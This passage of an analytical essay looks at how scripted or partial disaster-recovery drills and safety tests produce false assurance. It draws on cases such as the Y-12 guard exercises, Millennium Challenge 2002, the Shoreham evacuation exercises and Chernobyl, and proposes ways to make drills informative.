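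The companies also wrote most of these accounts themselves after embarrassing failures, so they had a reason to describe the causes as "non-obvious dependencies" rather than as risks that somebody had accepted. The cases are unrepresentative because companies rarely publish long accounts of drills whose omissions caused no trouble. They can show how omissions do damage, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

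A deliberate omission can also depend on an assumption that nobody has checked. Cloudflare kept its logging systems out of its high availability cluster. Its engineers reasoned that if those systems failed, logs would wait elsewhere in the network and arrive late, which seemed acceptable. During an outage in November 2023, customers who relied on Logpush permanently lost most of their logs from that period.

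## Scripted drills and staged conditions

Larkfield's engineer made the company's complete drill easier in several ways, some of them sensible. The table lists the main kinds of scripting separately because each makes different evidence unreliable.

| Kind of scripting | Example at Larkfield | Legitimate reason | What the drill can no longer show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | The engineer picks a Sunday six weeks ahead. | Customers and staff can prepare for the disruption. | Whether the company could recover on an ordinary day |
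| Prepared equipment | The engineer replaces the unreadable backup the night before. | Some machines are dangerous, or suffer damage, if nobody readies them. | What condition a disaster would have found the equipment in |
| Picked staff | Both experts keep the day clear. | Risky work needs competent people, and trainees need a teacher. | Whether the people on duty could do it |
| Fixed or corrected outcome | Someone supplies the missing password and records a pass. | The team can go on to rehearse the remaining steps. | Whether the plan works |

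Advance notice can tell staff when a drill will happen or which fault it will involve. Staff who know a drill is on Tuesday may check the backups on Monday, and if they also know it will destroy the database server, they can rehearse that one repair until they know it by heart. Except in a lesson, it is hard to think of a safety reason for telling them which fault to expect.

An arrangement made for a drill can give false assurance if it could turn a failure into a pass and would not be available in a real disaster. A backup made the night before is one example, because the most recent backup in a real disaster might be older. Placing a fire extinguisher beside the generator is acceptable because it makes the drill safer without making recovery easier.

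### Preconditioning in nuclear plants

Nuclear plants have pumps, valves and generators that stand idle for months but must work immediately in an accident, so staff test them on a schedule. Running, adjusting or servicing one of these components shortly before its test is called preconditioning. If a mechanic greases a stiff valve an hour before testing it, the result doesn't show whether the valve would have moved if an accident had happened before it was greased.

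The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission addressed preconditioning in a 1997 notice, *Preconditioning of plant structures, systems, and components before ASME code inservice testing*. Its guidance for inspectors, *Preconditioning of Structures, Systems, and Components Before Determining Operability*, covers "evaluating the acceptability" of what plant staff have done. The Commission therefore judges preconditioning case by case, and some of it can be acceptable.

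The guidance describes the tests as checks that equipment has not degraded, which suggests that preparation defeats a test if it could hide degradation, as greasing the valve could. Circulating oil through a large diesel engine before a test start is easier to defend because it prevents needless wear. But if the engine would have to start without that oil in an emergency, the test shows less about an emergency start, and somebody should at least record the difference.

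The mechanic could test the valve first and grease it at eleven. This takes no more work than the reverse order, and it preserves the evidence of the valve's condition before servicing. Larkfield's engineer could likewise have tried to restore from the unreadable backup, recorded the failure, and then made a fresh copy and carried on.

A component can also pass because the test is too easy. In a notice about emergency pumps, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told plants that it had issued several violations because staff had concentrated on the routine test requirements "without ensuring that design requirements were met". Even if nobody has touched a pump before a routine test, it can pass without anyone having shown that it would deliver the flow that the plant's designers assumed in an accident.

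Comparing how often equipment fails in tests with how often it fails in real emergencies would show how much tests overstate its reliability. Emergency diesel generators, which power a nuclear plant when the outside supply fails, suit this comparison because they start often in tests and occasionally in real emergencies. Suppose, with invented figures, that generators fail in 1% of test starts and 3% of real ones. By the rule of three, a plant with 50 real starts and no failures still couldn't rule out a failure rate of about 6%. Telling 1% from 3% with any confidence would take a few hundred real starts, so engineers would have to pool records from many plants. But even with that data, preconditioning (preparing equipment just before its test) would be only one possible explanation for the difference, since generators may also have to run far longer in a real power failure than in a test.

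### The guards at Y-12

The Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes components for American nuclear weapons and stores enriched uranium. Its guards practise defending it against mock attackers. These are security exercises, not recovery drills, but investigators have documented in unusual detail how people staged them. A live test cost $50,000 to $85,000, so the site simulated attacks on a computer and checked only some of the results with real people.

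On 26 June 2003, guards at a Department of Energy site faced four mock attacks in a performance test. Simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two, but they won all four, which made the site manager suspicious enough to start an inquiry. The department's Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) reports that two of the participating guards had watched the simulations of all four attacks the day before the test.

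Both denied that this had affected what they did or what they told others. But when the inspectors watched the simulations, they saw that certain events would reveal which attack was under way. Richardson (2004) told Congress in *Statement of Herbert Richardson* that the guards could have used this to identify the target at the start of each scenario and respond accordingly. The inspectors also heard that after the first attack, the order of the other three, which was supposed to be secret, had spread among the lower ranks.

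The four wins don't prove that the preview helped. The simulations may have been too pessimistic, and the guards may have been better than expected. Y-12 had run the test to find out, because it needed realistic data for its security plan. Once two guards had seen the attacks in advance, nobody could tell skill from foreknowledge, and Richardson called the results "tainted and unreliable". Even if both men's denials were true, the test could not provide the data Y-12 needed.

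The inspectors then interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several described a pattern going back to the mid-1980s:

- Managers told guards which building and wall the attackers would target. Before one exercise in late 2000 or early 2001, guards learned about three weeks ahead how many attackers to expect and where a diversion would take place.
- Guards followed the mock attackers as they toured the site to prepare.
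- Somebody parked trucks where the defenders could shoot from behind them.
- Guards disabled the laser equipment that registers simulated gunshots, by taking out the batteries or by smearing the sensors with mud or Vaseline, so that they could not "die".
- Managers replaced less prepared guards with the best ones, and kept others armed on stand-by, which could add six or seven defenders to the shift.

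The inspectors found these accounts credible but had no documents to support or refute them. Two employees of Wackenhut, the security company that had guarded the site since 2000, denied passing on secret information. They said that training concentrated on the most vulnerable places, which the tests also targeted, so a guard might wrongly conclude that someone had leaked the plan. That could explain why guards expected an attack on a particular building, but it does not easily explain how they knew the exact number of attackers.

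The claim about stand-by guards has better support, because a Wackenhut official had admitted it to a senior official at the department. To fix the problem, the company began taking a "snapshot" of where every guard was at a given moment and starting the exercise from those positions. Larkfield could copy this by drawing a past date from the staff rota and letting only the people who worked that day take part. The engineer could then no longer pick the team, even if the drill still happened on a convenient Sunday with plenty of notice.

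Wackenhut also helped plan the tests its own guards took. The inspectors asked the department to consider whether one contractor should do both, and recommended "firewalls" between planners and defenders.

Test secrecy failed again nine years later, when the department sent inspectors to examine the guards' knowledge and skills after a real security breach at Y-12 on 28 July 2012. *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (Friedman, 2012) investigated how the guards got one of the tests beforehand. According to *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test*, officials had emailed the encrypted test to the site's main contractor without specifically telling recipients to keep it secret. The contractor forwarded it to a manager at the guard company, and it then reached shift captains and their subordinates, who treated it as a "training aid".

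The document's heading was "Y-12 Protective Force Test Key". Employees said they hadn't noticed it, which Friedman found "not to be credible", according to Oak Ridge Today. He could not disprove their claim that nobody meant to cheat. This time the department postponed the test and rewrote it, so the leak did not produce a false pass. The guard company was Wackenhut under a new name, and it later lost the contract.

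A test run by outsiders may have gone differently. POGO's *Oak Ridge Y-12 Facility Fails to Protect Nuclear Materials During Mock Test* reports that a department inspection team found the guards could not adequately protect the uranium. Witnesses called the results "pretty ugly". POGO is a campaign group that relied on unnamed sources, and the attacks presumably differed from those in 2003, so the result only hints at how much the site's own arrangements had helped the guards.

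### Millennium Challenge 2002

The alleged staging at Y-12 happened out of sight, but the people in charge of Millennium Challenge 2002, an American war game, openly corrected outcomes and defended doing so.

The game ran from 24 July to 15 August 2002 and cost $250 million, according to the National Security Archive (2024). More than 13,500 service members took part, some in live manoeuvres and others in linked computer simulations. The US Joint Forces Command wanted to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept for winning wars faster with better information. The scenario was set in 2007, and the American side was called Blue. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, played its opponent, Red, a rogue commander in a Middle Eastern country.

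Van Riper criticised the game at length in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which the Pentagon partly declassified in 2024. The report quotes the command's analysis plan, which defined success as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the concept, but did not include rejection.

Red expected an attack and struck first, with aircraft, boats and missiles. According to the National Security Archive, Red beat the simulated battle group in ten minutes. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience reviewed the hits and judged that Red had destroyed major warships and amphibious ships. The game's controllers ruled that Blue had lost four ships, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. According to Van Riper, the controllers had started from the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF to continue the exercise" and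 set the losses to fit.

From 29 July the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and gave orders directly to Red's forces, including one to switch on their air-defence radars and "absorb expected BLUE strikes". If the strikes didn't destroy the defences, controllers would turn them off. On 5 August the controllers scripted a surrender on two of four disputed islands because Blue could not gather enough force to take them all. Blue's sensors could not find Red's commander, so the controllers scripted the commander's location every day until a planned death on 9 August. Blue also fired 67 more missile interceptors than it could have owned in 2007, even on an optimistic schedule.

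General Kernan, who headed Joint Forces Command, answered the criticism in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He mainly argued that Van Riper had judged an experiment as if it were an exercise. An exercise measures whether forces are ready to fight, whereas the command was testing ideas and needed to reach each planned event to collect data on it. Real troops were waiting, and the transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours. If Red had contaminated the landing area with simulated chemical weapons, a real commander would have waited for them to disperse, but the experiment's schedule didn't allow for that delay.

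(Van Riper had heard other reasons at the time. The exercise director said that chemical weapons didn't fit the Red commander's "persona", and controllers later refused a second request because of secrecy rules.)

CNN's *Pentagon Briefing* (2002) records a similar defence by General Pace, who "absolutely" believed that the game was not rigged. He said that when free play and an experiment happen together, "something has to give occasionally". *IX. How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006) quotes his argument for restarting, which was that it made more sense to "put me back to life" than to leave a defeated force idle.

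Kernan also disputed what the sinking proved. The real ships in the game had to stay in authorised training lanes near the coast, and the simulation copied their positions, which put the fleet within sight of the enemy when it would normally have stayed over the horizon. Controllers had also switched off some of the ships' automatic defences because they kept attacking civilian traffic in the simulation. Van Riper's naval reviewer allowed for one such fault, which had stopped Blue from shooting down air-launched missiles, but removing all of those hits saved only one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*. The recount did not correct for the fleet's position, so the sinking was itself imperfect evidence.

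Restarting the game was reasonable. Sending 13,500 people home in the first week would have wasted the money, and a restart preserves the first result if somebody records it. The organisers did learn from that result. Major General Dean Cash, who ran the command's experiments, told reporters that the new intelligence method had "obviously" failed, because Blue's staff did not foresee the attack. Kernan put forward only two of the four main concepts and said the others needed more work.

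The later scripting makes the game much harder to defend as a test of how to win a war, though it could still test other things, such as communications. Blue's commander, aboard an aircraft, planned a landing while in contact with more than 400 planners and commanders, and lost the connection for only about 15 minutes. That result holds whether or not Red fought back, but a claim that Blue's methods defeat an enemy who adapts needs such an enemy, and Blue no longer faced one after 29 July. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* nevertheless calls the game the "most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date". The game was extensive, but "realistic" is hard to justify given the later scripting.

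Van Riper listed each restriction and rated how badly it damaged the assessment, a method drill organisers could copy. He rated the damage as minor for one-sided news coverage, moderate for the controllers' early "time jump" past Red's first attacks, and very significant for the loss of a thinking opponent. He was hardly neutral, but a reader can accept his list and disagree with his ratings.

Suppose a full restoration drill at Larkfield stops in the third hour because nobody on the team has the password for the backups. The managing director knows it and reads it out so that the team can continue. This is a good decision, because the team may find two more faults by the evening. An accurate record would state that recovery failed in the third hour and that the later steps worked with help. If the engineer writes "restored in seven hours, target met", a failed recovery is recorded as a success.

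### A chosen date and a random one

Imagine that Larkfield could rebuild everything within eight hours on 240 days of the year. It could not do so on the other 125, because the engineer is away on 60 of them, the latest backup is unreadable on 40, and a software change is half finished on 25. A better-run competitor could do it on 350 days.

If each company chooses its own drill date, Larkfield's engineer picks a day when they will be at work, finishes the software change and checks the backup, and Larkfield passes. The competitor also passes. Both would pass every year, so the directors could never tell from the results which of the two companies they are running.

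If a computer picks the date and it is revealed only that morning, Larkfield passes just 66% of the time and the competitor 96%, though the people and the plan are the same. A single pass is still weak evidence, so random dates help mainly by making repeated drills informative. A director who thought the company equally likely to be as good as the competitor or only as good as Larkfield should raise the probability that it matches the competitor from 50% to 59% after one pass, and to 87% after five passes on independently chosen dates.

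A first drill should be held on a chosen date, because the staff are still learning and a mistake could harm customers. The difference between the two pass rates also shows how much the company's results depend on preparation it could not do before a fire.

Cancellations can easily undo the benefit of a random date. Most companies would want somebody to have the power to call the drill off, and there are good reasons to use it, such as a real outage that is already under way. But if Larkfield's managing director also calls it off whenever the engineer is on holiday, a backup looks doubtful or an upgrade is unfinished, the computer will keep drawing dates until it picks one of the 240 good days. The drill would then be random in name only. Larkfield would learn more about its chances after a fire from the cancelled dates, and the reasons for each, than from the pass.

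## How a passed drill becomes unwarranted confidence

Suppose Larkfield's managing director keeps calling off the restoration drill until a day when it is sure to pass. It passes, and the engineer writes a two-page report, which the managing director summarizes for the other directors as "Full recovery test passed." They had been thinking of hiring a second engineer but decide they can manage with one.

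The usual argument against weak drills has four premises, and all of them hold in this story:

1. The drill was weak evidence, because it would probably have passed even with a broken recovery plan.
2. Somebody reported the result upwards without its limits.
3. The leaders who read the report became more confident than the evidence justified.
4. Because of that confidence, they gave up a better test or a precaution.

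The first three claims are enough for false assurance, and the fourth makes it harmful. If the directors would never have hired a second engineer anyway, their mistaken belief may do no harm. The argument is weaker than it sounds, because all four claims have to be true. If each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is only 41%.

### Fantasy documents and rituals of verification

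The sociologist Lee Clarke studied plans for reactor meltdowns, huge oil spills and nuclear war, and in *Mission Improbable* calls many of them "fantasy documents", which have no chance of succeeding but serve as symbols of control, order and stability. Guillén (2001), reviewing the book, retells the case of the US Postal Service's plan for nuclear war, which set out the chain of command, who would replace anyone who died, and what transport was available. In the early 1980s members of Congress asked who would be left to write or read letters.

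Organisations often base such plans on disasters they understand. An electricity company repairs power lines after storms every year and plans for that well. Reactor accidents are too rare for anyone to know much about coping with them, so the company models its reactor plan on its storm plan, and an unknown danger becomes an acceptable risk on paper. Clarke attributes these plans to conflicts among companies, regulators, courts, consultants and protest groups, rather than to scheming executives.

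Even a legally binding plan can exist mostly on paper. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, Alyeska was responsible for the immediate response. It represented the seven oil companies that owned the Alaska pipeline. Clarke spent ten days there that July and reported that some of the aircraft and oil-dispersing chemicals were in places such as Arizona.

In Clarke's account, the plans are meant to reassure outsiders, so outsiders may be the ones falsely assured. If Larkfield's engineer and directors all know that the drill was easy, and only the insurer believes in it, the risk is that the insurer won't demand precautions it otherwise would have.

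In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*, Michael Power of the London School of Economics describes an explosion of audits in Britain and North America since the early 1980s, covering medicine, teaching, technology and the environment, and traces it to political demands. A check can succeed as a ritual because somebody has visibly looked, even if it reveals little about whether things work.

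The theory closest to recovery drills comes from safety engineering. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, use "probative blindness" to describe how safety activities can give unwarranted assurance. "Probative" means able to prove something. One way to look for it is to ask, before a drill, which result would make anyone less confident. If the directors would blame any failure on bad luck and count any success as proof, the drill can't change their minds. Larkfield could have this problem even with an excellent recovery plan, whereas a fantasy document is a bad plan by definition.

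### The Shoreham exercises

One of Clarke's examples is the plan to evacuate Long Island, New York, in a nuclear accident, which Clarke also wrote about with Charles Perrow, a sociologist of accidents. The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) spent 22 years and more than $5 billion building a nuclear plant there, at Shoreham. To get a full operating licence, it had to convince the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that there was a workable plan for protecting people nearby.

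Suffolk County refused to write an emergency plan because it had concluded that local conditions made effective emergency planning impossible, and New York State refused as well. But Congress had allowed the NRC to consider a utility's own plan, so LILCO wrote one and staffed an emergency organisation with its own people. On 13 February 1986, its staff exercised the plan without the state or the county.

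FEMA evaluated the exercise, and the NRC's *FEMA Post Exercise Report for Shoreham Emergency Exercise of February 13, 1986* (1986) lists deficiencies including a delay in clearing an obstacle to traffic and a shortage of copying machines at the news centre, which left reporters without printed copies of the emergency broadcasts. These faults were real but had little to do with the county's main objections. The sociologist Kai Erikson, in *Direct Testimony of Dr. Kai T. Erikson on Behalf of Suffolk County*, addressed "role conflict", which arises when emergency workers must choose between their duties and getting their own families out. Nobody's family is in danger during an exercise, so people turn up whether or not they would in an accident, which gave the exercise a likelihood ratio of about 1 on that point.

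An NRC licensing board later had to decide whether the exercise had revealed any "fundamental flaws" in the plan, meaning deficiencies serious enough to rule out "reasonable assurance" that people could and would be protected. Because an exercise can't reveal flaws in anything it leaves out, a narrower exercise is easier to pass under this rule unless somebody also judges whether it covered enough.

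LILCO held another exercise in June 1988. It wrote the objectives itself, and FEMA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewed them. This time FEMA found no deficiencies, though it listed some areas for correction. LILCO may well have improved, but the result would be more convincing if someone else had set the objectives.

FEMA was eventually persuaded, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #74*, but by then rising costs and local opposition had decided the Shoreham plant's future. The state took it over and dismantled it. The plant never ran commercially, so no accident tested the plan.

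The Shoreham nuclear plant exercise was weak, but it is a poor example of false assurance because everyone involved knew its limits. In GAO's *Federal Involvement in Preparedness Exercise at Shoreham Nuclear Plant* (1986), Congress's auditors told a senator that FEMA had not made its usual judgment of whether the plan was adequate overall. GAO's *Unique Features of Shoreham Nuclear Plant Emergency Planning* attributes this to a challenge to LILCO's legal right to carry out the plan, and notes that utility staff had tested it without state or local participation. Meanwhile the county, the state and a nearby town fought the plan before the NRC's boards. Opponents who can contest a plan in legal proceedings are good protection against a flattering summary, but most companies' recovery drills have no such opponents.

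### What reaches the directors

The best-supported premise is that many drills are weak evidence, because anyone with a list of what a drill included can check it. The wording of the result can also hide weaknesses. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a guide to building safety arguments, suggests asking whether an unreliable system could also have "Passed N tests". It could, if somebody ran the tests until enough of them passed. The guide replaces that wording with "N successive failure-free demands and no other failures". If Larkfield attempts five restorations and completes three, it can truthfully report that it "passed three recovery tests", but it can't truthfully use the guide's wording.

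There is less evidence about how often reports to decision-makers leave out a drill's limits. Gelderen (2017) studied how hospital boards use internal audits. The auditors interviewed staff and visited sites, which let them pick up "soft signals" such as an unsafe culture or people who couldn't work together. Boards said the written audit reports left these signals out, but they still considered the audits effective and used them to find problems and change hospital policy. Information was lost between the auditors and the boards, but the boards knew something was missing, so the reports can't have misled them completely.

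The US military's final report on Millennium Challenge is a worse case, because it called that heavily scripted game "realistic". FEMA did the opposite when it refused to endorse the Shoreham plan. A few examples on each side don't show which is normal. Researchers could find out fairly easily by comparing a hundred summaries sent to boards with the logs of the drills they describe.

Passing a drill probably makes leaders more confident, but the evidence is mostly indirect. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, observe that consulting experts, combining several opinions and using a formal technique all increase confidence in a risk estimate, and ask when such estimates are valid. A drill with observers and a signed report may make directors more confident for similar reasons. The industry surveys that find high confidence and little testing don't help much, because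 they didn't record how confident respondents were before their last drill.

The same event can also reassure directors and alarm an engineer. In *Warning, or False Alarm*, Sandman (2015) considers why safety professionals take near misses as warnings while most other people take them as good news. Sandman suggests that people who already know a habit often causes accidents see a near miss as a warning, while people who don't know how dangerous it is see evidence that the risk is low. Larkfield had a near miss when the engineer found the unreadable backup the night before the drill. The engineer, who knows how often backups fail, might worry about all the other backups, while the directors might conclude that the company catches its problems in time.

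### Whether confidence displaces precaution

The most important premise, that confidence displaces precautions, also has the least support. Guillén complains that Clarke wavers on this point. In some places, Clarke suggests that fantasy documents have no effect because daily work carries on regardless. Towards the end of the book, Clarke writes that they make organisations less vigilant and less likely to learn, and that prevention can suffer once people believe in the plan. Guillén suspects that the second view is right but says the book needed a clearer and better-supported answer.

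A passed drill could plausibly create unwarranted confidence. Sandman (2018) argues that every precaution also tells people they are safer than before, which implies that other precautions may be unnecessary. Another possible mechanism doesn't depend on confidence. The theoretical paper *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks* (Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, 2022) points out that some safety documents let work go ahead past an organisational obstacle, such as a contract requirement. If Larkfield's insurer demands a recovery test every year, an easy pass removes the only outside pressure to run a harder one, even if nobody at Larkfield believes the result.

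Attention may also shift. LSE's *Reforming auditing and risk management to improve governance* summarises Power's later argument that easy-to-audit risks received more attention than difficult and complex ones, a weakness that the financial crisis exposed. This is the university's own account of its professor's influence, and it doesn't measure how much attention shifted.

It is difficult to prove that paperwork displaces real safety work, as a military accident shows. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft was lost with all 14 people on board after leaking fuel ignited on a hot pipe. An outside contractor had prepared its safety case, a written argument that the aircraft was safe, in 2004–05 and had missed obvious risks. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the official inquiry, blames a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. The assurance was plainly unwarranted, but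 whether it came at the expense of real safety depends on what the air force would have done without the paperwork, which could have been anything from inspecting the pipes to doing nothing.

GitLab is a clearer example, and the best evidence that confidence leads people to take fewer precautions. Its staff had left one kind of backup switched off partly because they trusted the others. But that trust did not come from a passed drill, because GitLab did too little drilling and nobody had tested the main backup.

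The phrase "false sense of security" also deserves some suspicion. For decades, Sandman has kept a file of articles in which experts used it against precautions they disapproved of. Engineers who want money for a full restoration test have the same incentive to call a tabletop exercise dangerous when they mean that it isn't enough.

### What else a weak drill does

Defenders of weak drills can reply that drills have other uses. In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) argue that safety work is primarily a performance, and that preventing injuries is only part of its purpose. A drill that is mainly a performance can still be useful. Larkfield's clerks learn whom to phone at the storage firm, the engineer practises a restore, and the directors spend a morning thinking about recovery, which may be the year's best chance to ask them for a spare server. The Manchester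 hospital exercises in 2017 probably helped in this way, and Guillén notes that Clarke's own book includes several disasters that realistic planning made less severe.

The budget argument is the weakest of these, because a comfortable pass gives directors little reason to spend money. A drill that frightens them is probably more persuasive.

None of this refutes the false-assurance argument, because the same drill can train the staff and mislead the directors. Whether the drill helps overall depends on the size of each effect. Suppose the practice raises Larkfield's chance of recovering on time from 50% to 60%, but the drill also leads the directors to decide against a second engineer. The company is still better off for having held the drill if the engineer would have added another 5 percentage points, but worse off if the engineer would have added 15.

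A list of lessons is poor evidence that anyone learned. Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, argues that reports written after disasters are often fantasy documents themselves, produced to prove that somebody in authority has "done something". Birkland adds that it is difficult to test whether learning followed an extreme event. It is much easier to test this after a drill, because Larkfield can run the drill again.

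### The hindsight objection

Every drill leaves something out, so after a disaster an investigator can nearly always find one that omitted something important. Marcus and Nichols (1999), in *On the Edge*, write that victims' lawyers "invariably" find a smoking gun in warnings that people did not fully heed. The same events had occurred at plants in Ohio and Switzerland before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Before the gas leak at Bhopal, a journalist had warned of the danger and there had been an earlier leak.

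The same selection can make weak drills look guilty when they had no effect. Imagine 100 companies that lose their servers in fires:

| | Had run a weak drill | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered badly | 16 | 4 |
| Recovered well | 64 | 16 |

In this example, 16 of the 20 companies that recovered badly, or 80%, had run a weak drill, and so had 80% of the companies that recovered well. The drills therefore made no difference, but they seem to blame if you look only at the bad recoveries, which are the ones newspapers report.

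The objection is strong against most of the real cases in the earlier sections, which became public because something went wrong. It doesn't apply to facts that people could have checked beforehand. Cloudflare's list of tests showed that the company had never cut off its largest data centre, which would have been true even if the power had never failed.

Researchers can also examine the drills of companies that recovered well. Diane Vaughan took a similar approach when, after writing a well-known book on the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, she chose air traffic control as a "negative case", a system that mostly gets things right. *System Effects, Failure, and Repair* (Vaughan, 2023) discusses two cases. If the successful companies' drills were just as partial and staged, weak drills would be a poor explanation for the bad recoveries.

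### A study that could separate the effects

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins argue in *Safety Cases* that nobody has shown whether most safety activities work. They think it is pointless to test whether an activity has any effect, since it at least uses up money. Instead, they want researchers to write down rival explanations of how the activity changes what people do, then look for observations that fit one better than another. They doubt that managers would pay to prepare a safety case twice for an experiment, but a small recovery drill costs far less.

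Suppose a government has 300 similar offices, each running its own service, and researchers randomly assign them to three groups of 100. One group spends a day on recovery work of its choice, without a drill. The other two run the same partial drill. Managers in one of these groups receive a single line saying that the drill passed, while those in the other also receive a list of everything it left out. Every manager estimates the chance that the office could restore its service on time, both before the day's work and after it. For six months, the researchers record which managers book a full restoration, keep a paper fallback or pay for more equipment. Then outsiders run a full restoration at every office without warning.

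| Explanation | What the study would find if it is right |
|---|---|
| False assurance | Managers who saw only the pass are the most overconfident, and drop more precautions than either of the other groups. |
| An easy way to satisfy a requirement | Managers drop precautions after either report, even if they don't become more confident. |
| Training | Both groups that drilled restore their services faster than the group that didn't. |
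| Winning budgets | Both groups that drilled spend more on recovery than the group that didn't. |

More than one of these could be true. Comparing the two groups that drilled would isolate the effect of the report, since their staff had the same practice.

About 100 offices per group would be enough to detect a large effect, such as a fall from 60% to 40% in the share of offices keeping a paper fallback, about four times out of five. Smaller effects would need many more offices. The 300 full restorations would be expensive, though a government might want them anyway. A cheaper experiment could test within a week how a summary affects confidence, by giving directors invented drill reports and asking them to divide a budget, but they may be more or less careful with imaginary money than with real money.

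Researchers could study real disasters by having organisations deposit their drill records with an outside body before anything goes wrong. They would then examine every later incident, including routine ones that ended well, and rate the drills without knowing how the recoveries went. This would keep hindsight from influencing the ratings, but well-run companies probably both hold better drills and recover better, so researchers could still mistake the effects of good management for the effects of drills.

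## Why organisations avoid realistic full-scale tests

Very few organisations would volunteer for an unannounced full restoration like the one at the end of that study. *Chaos Engineering Meetups*, a blog post from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes asking people whether they have a backup data centre. They usually say that of course they do. When asked how often they move everything to it at once, they tend to respond with an "embarrassed silence". The post explains that people are scared of causing an outage.

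Organisations sometimes have good reasons to avoid a realistic full-scale test. A reason is good if it would still persuade an organisation that had to pay for everybody's losses, including its customers'. A manager's wish to avoid blame can't meet that standard, but the cost of the test, the loss of service while it runs and the danger to people all can.

### Tests that did harm

GitHub caused an outage with a test on 29 June 2023. It had built a second connection to the internet in case the first one failed, and had been sending part of its real traffic through it since January. According to GitHub (2023), engineers then tested whether the second connection could carry the traffic alone. It couldn't, because of a mistake in its network settings, and GitHub went down in parts of North and South America for about 32 minutes. The engineers switched back within two minutes of the alert, but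 traffic took longer to recover. If the first connection had failed, they would have had no working connection to switch back to. Finding the mistake was probably worth a half-hour outage, although the users affected had no say in the decision.

In September 2016, ING Bank tested the fire-suppression system in its main data centre in Bucharest and caused damage it could not undo. The system puts out fires by flooding the room with inert gas. Motherboard's *A Loud Sound Just Shut Down a Bank's Data Center* reports that the gas came out at a higher pressure than expected, with a noise of more than 130 decibels, and that the vibration destroyed dozens of hard drives. A spokeswoman told Motherboard that "the drill went as designed, but we had collateral damage". Customers could not use their debit cards or online banking for ten hours. DCD's *Noise from fire drill breaks ING Bank data center*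 puts the number of customers affected at more than a million.

The accident also forced ING to carry out a real recovery, with a cold start at its backup data centre. The bank first made an extra copy of its database to protect the data, which would have added to the delay.

ING could have made the test safer. Siemens had warned a year earlier that noise from gas fire-suppression systems could disturb hard drives, and a consultant quoted by DCD recommends fitting baffles to the nozzles or moving them away from the equipment. Skipping the test would not have removed the danger, since a small fire or a false alarm could have released the same gas and done the same damage. In September 2017, an accidental gas release during routine maintenance disrupted some of Microsoft's cloud services in Europe for about seven hours (Fortune, 2017).

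Some drills kill people. *Review of Lifeboat and Launching Systems' Accidents* (2001), by Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB), examined ten years of the agency's records on merchant ships. It found that accidents with lifeboats and their launching gear had killed 12 seafarers and injured 87, all during exercises or tests. All other causes together had killed 73. Neither Britain nor Australia had any record of a real evacuation by lifeboat from its own ships, though both knew of some from ships under other flags.

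A lifeboat drill can leave the boat more dangerous than before. Seven of the 12 deaths involved the hooks that hold the boat, which often opened too early because a crew had not reset them properly after the previous launch. CHIRP's *Lifeboat Drills*, from a British confidential safety-reporting programme, criticises international rules for calling for realistic drills but giving little guidance on hoisting the boats back up, when most accidents happen. MAIB suggests having fewer people on board at the riskiest moments, which would still let a crew practise launching the boat. If crews gave up the drills, nobody would have the skill. This worried the investigators because they had heard that some crews no longer thought drills were safe.

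### Chernobyl

The accident at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine, the worst in the history of nuclear power, began during a test of emergency equipment. If the plant lost its outside electricity, pumps still had to move cooling water through the reactor. A turbine keeps spinning for a while after its steam supply stops, and the designers wanted to use that motion to generate electricity for the pumps. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, an attempt the previous year had failed because the power ran down too quickly, so the staff planned to test new voltage regulators.

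*The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, reprints a Soviet commission's finding that this test should have been part of the checks before Unit 4 started work in December 1983, but nobody ran it. Engineers had tried it in 1982 on the neighbouring Unit 3, where the turbine could not supply suitable current for long enough. They tried again with improved equipment in 1984 and 1985.

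On 25 April 1986 the staff began reducing Unit 4's power for another attempt. The controller of the Kiev electricity grid asked them to wait, and the reactor ran at half power for about 11 hours. When they resumed, its heat output fell to 30 megawatts, and they could raise it only to 200, although the procedure called for 700. They went ahead anyway, with nearly all the control rods, which slow the reaction, out of the core. In that state, steam bubbles in the cooling water made the reaction speed up, which made more steam.

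At 1:23 the next morning the staff shut off the turbine's steam, and the pumps began to slow. Thirty-six seconds later an operator pressed the emergency button to push the rods back in. Because of a design flaw, the rods at first sped up the reaction in the lower part of the core, and within seconds the power surged and destroyed the reactor. The advisers think this flaw was probably decisive. Engineers had discovered it at another plant in 1983, but nobody had corrected it. *Nuclear Reactor Temperature Runaway* (Marsh, 2023) lists 31 deaths, excluding later deaths from cancer.

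The IAEA advisers criticised the staff, saying the operators "did not stop and think" when they couldn't reach the planned power, but gave most weight to the reactor's physical characteristics. The Soviet commission found nothing wrong with testing the equipment realistically. It blamed the people who planned the test for not understanding how the reactor would behave, and noted that the rules did not require plant managers to get approval from the reactor's designers or the regulator.

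Chernobyl therefore supports outside review and deciding beforehand when to abandon a test more strongly than it supports not testing. Skipping the test in 1983 may have increased the danger, because the same test would probably have been much safer before Unit 4 went into service. With new fuel, steam bubbles slowed the reaction in this type of reactor instead of speeding it up.

### When a test is worth its cost

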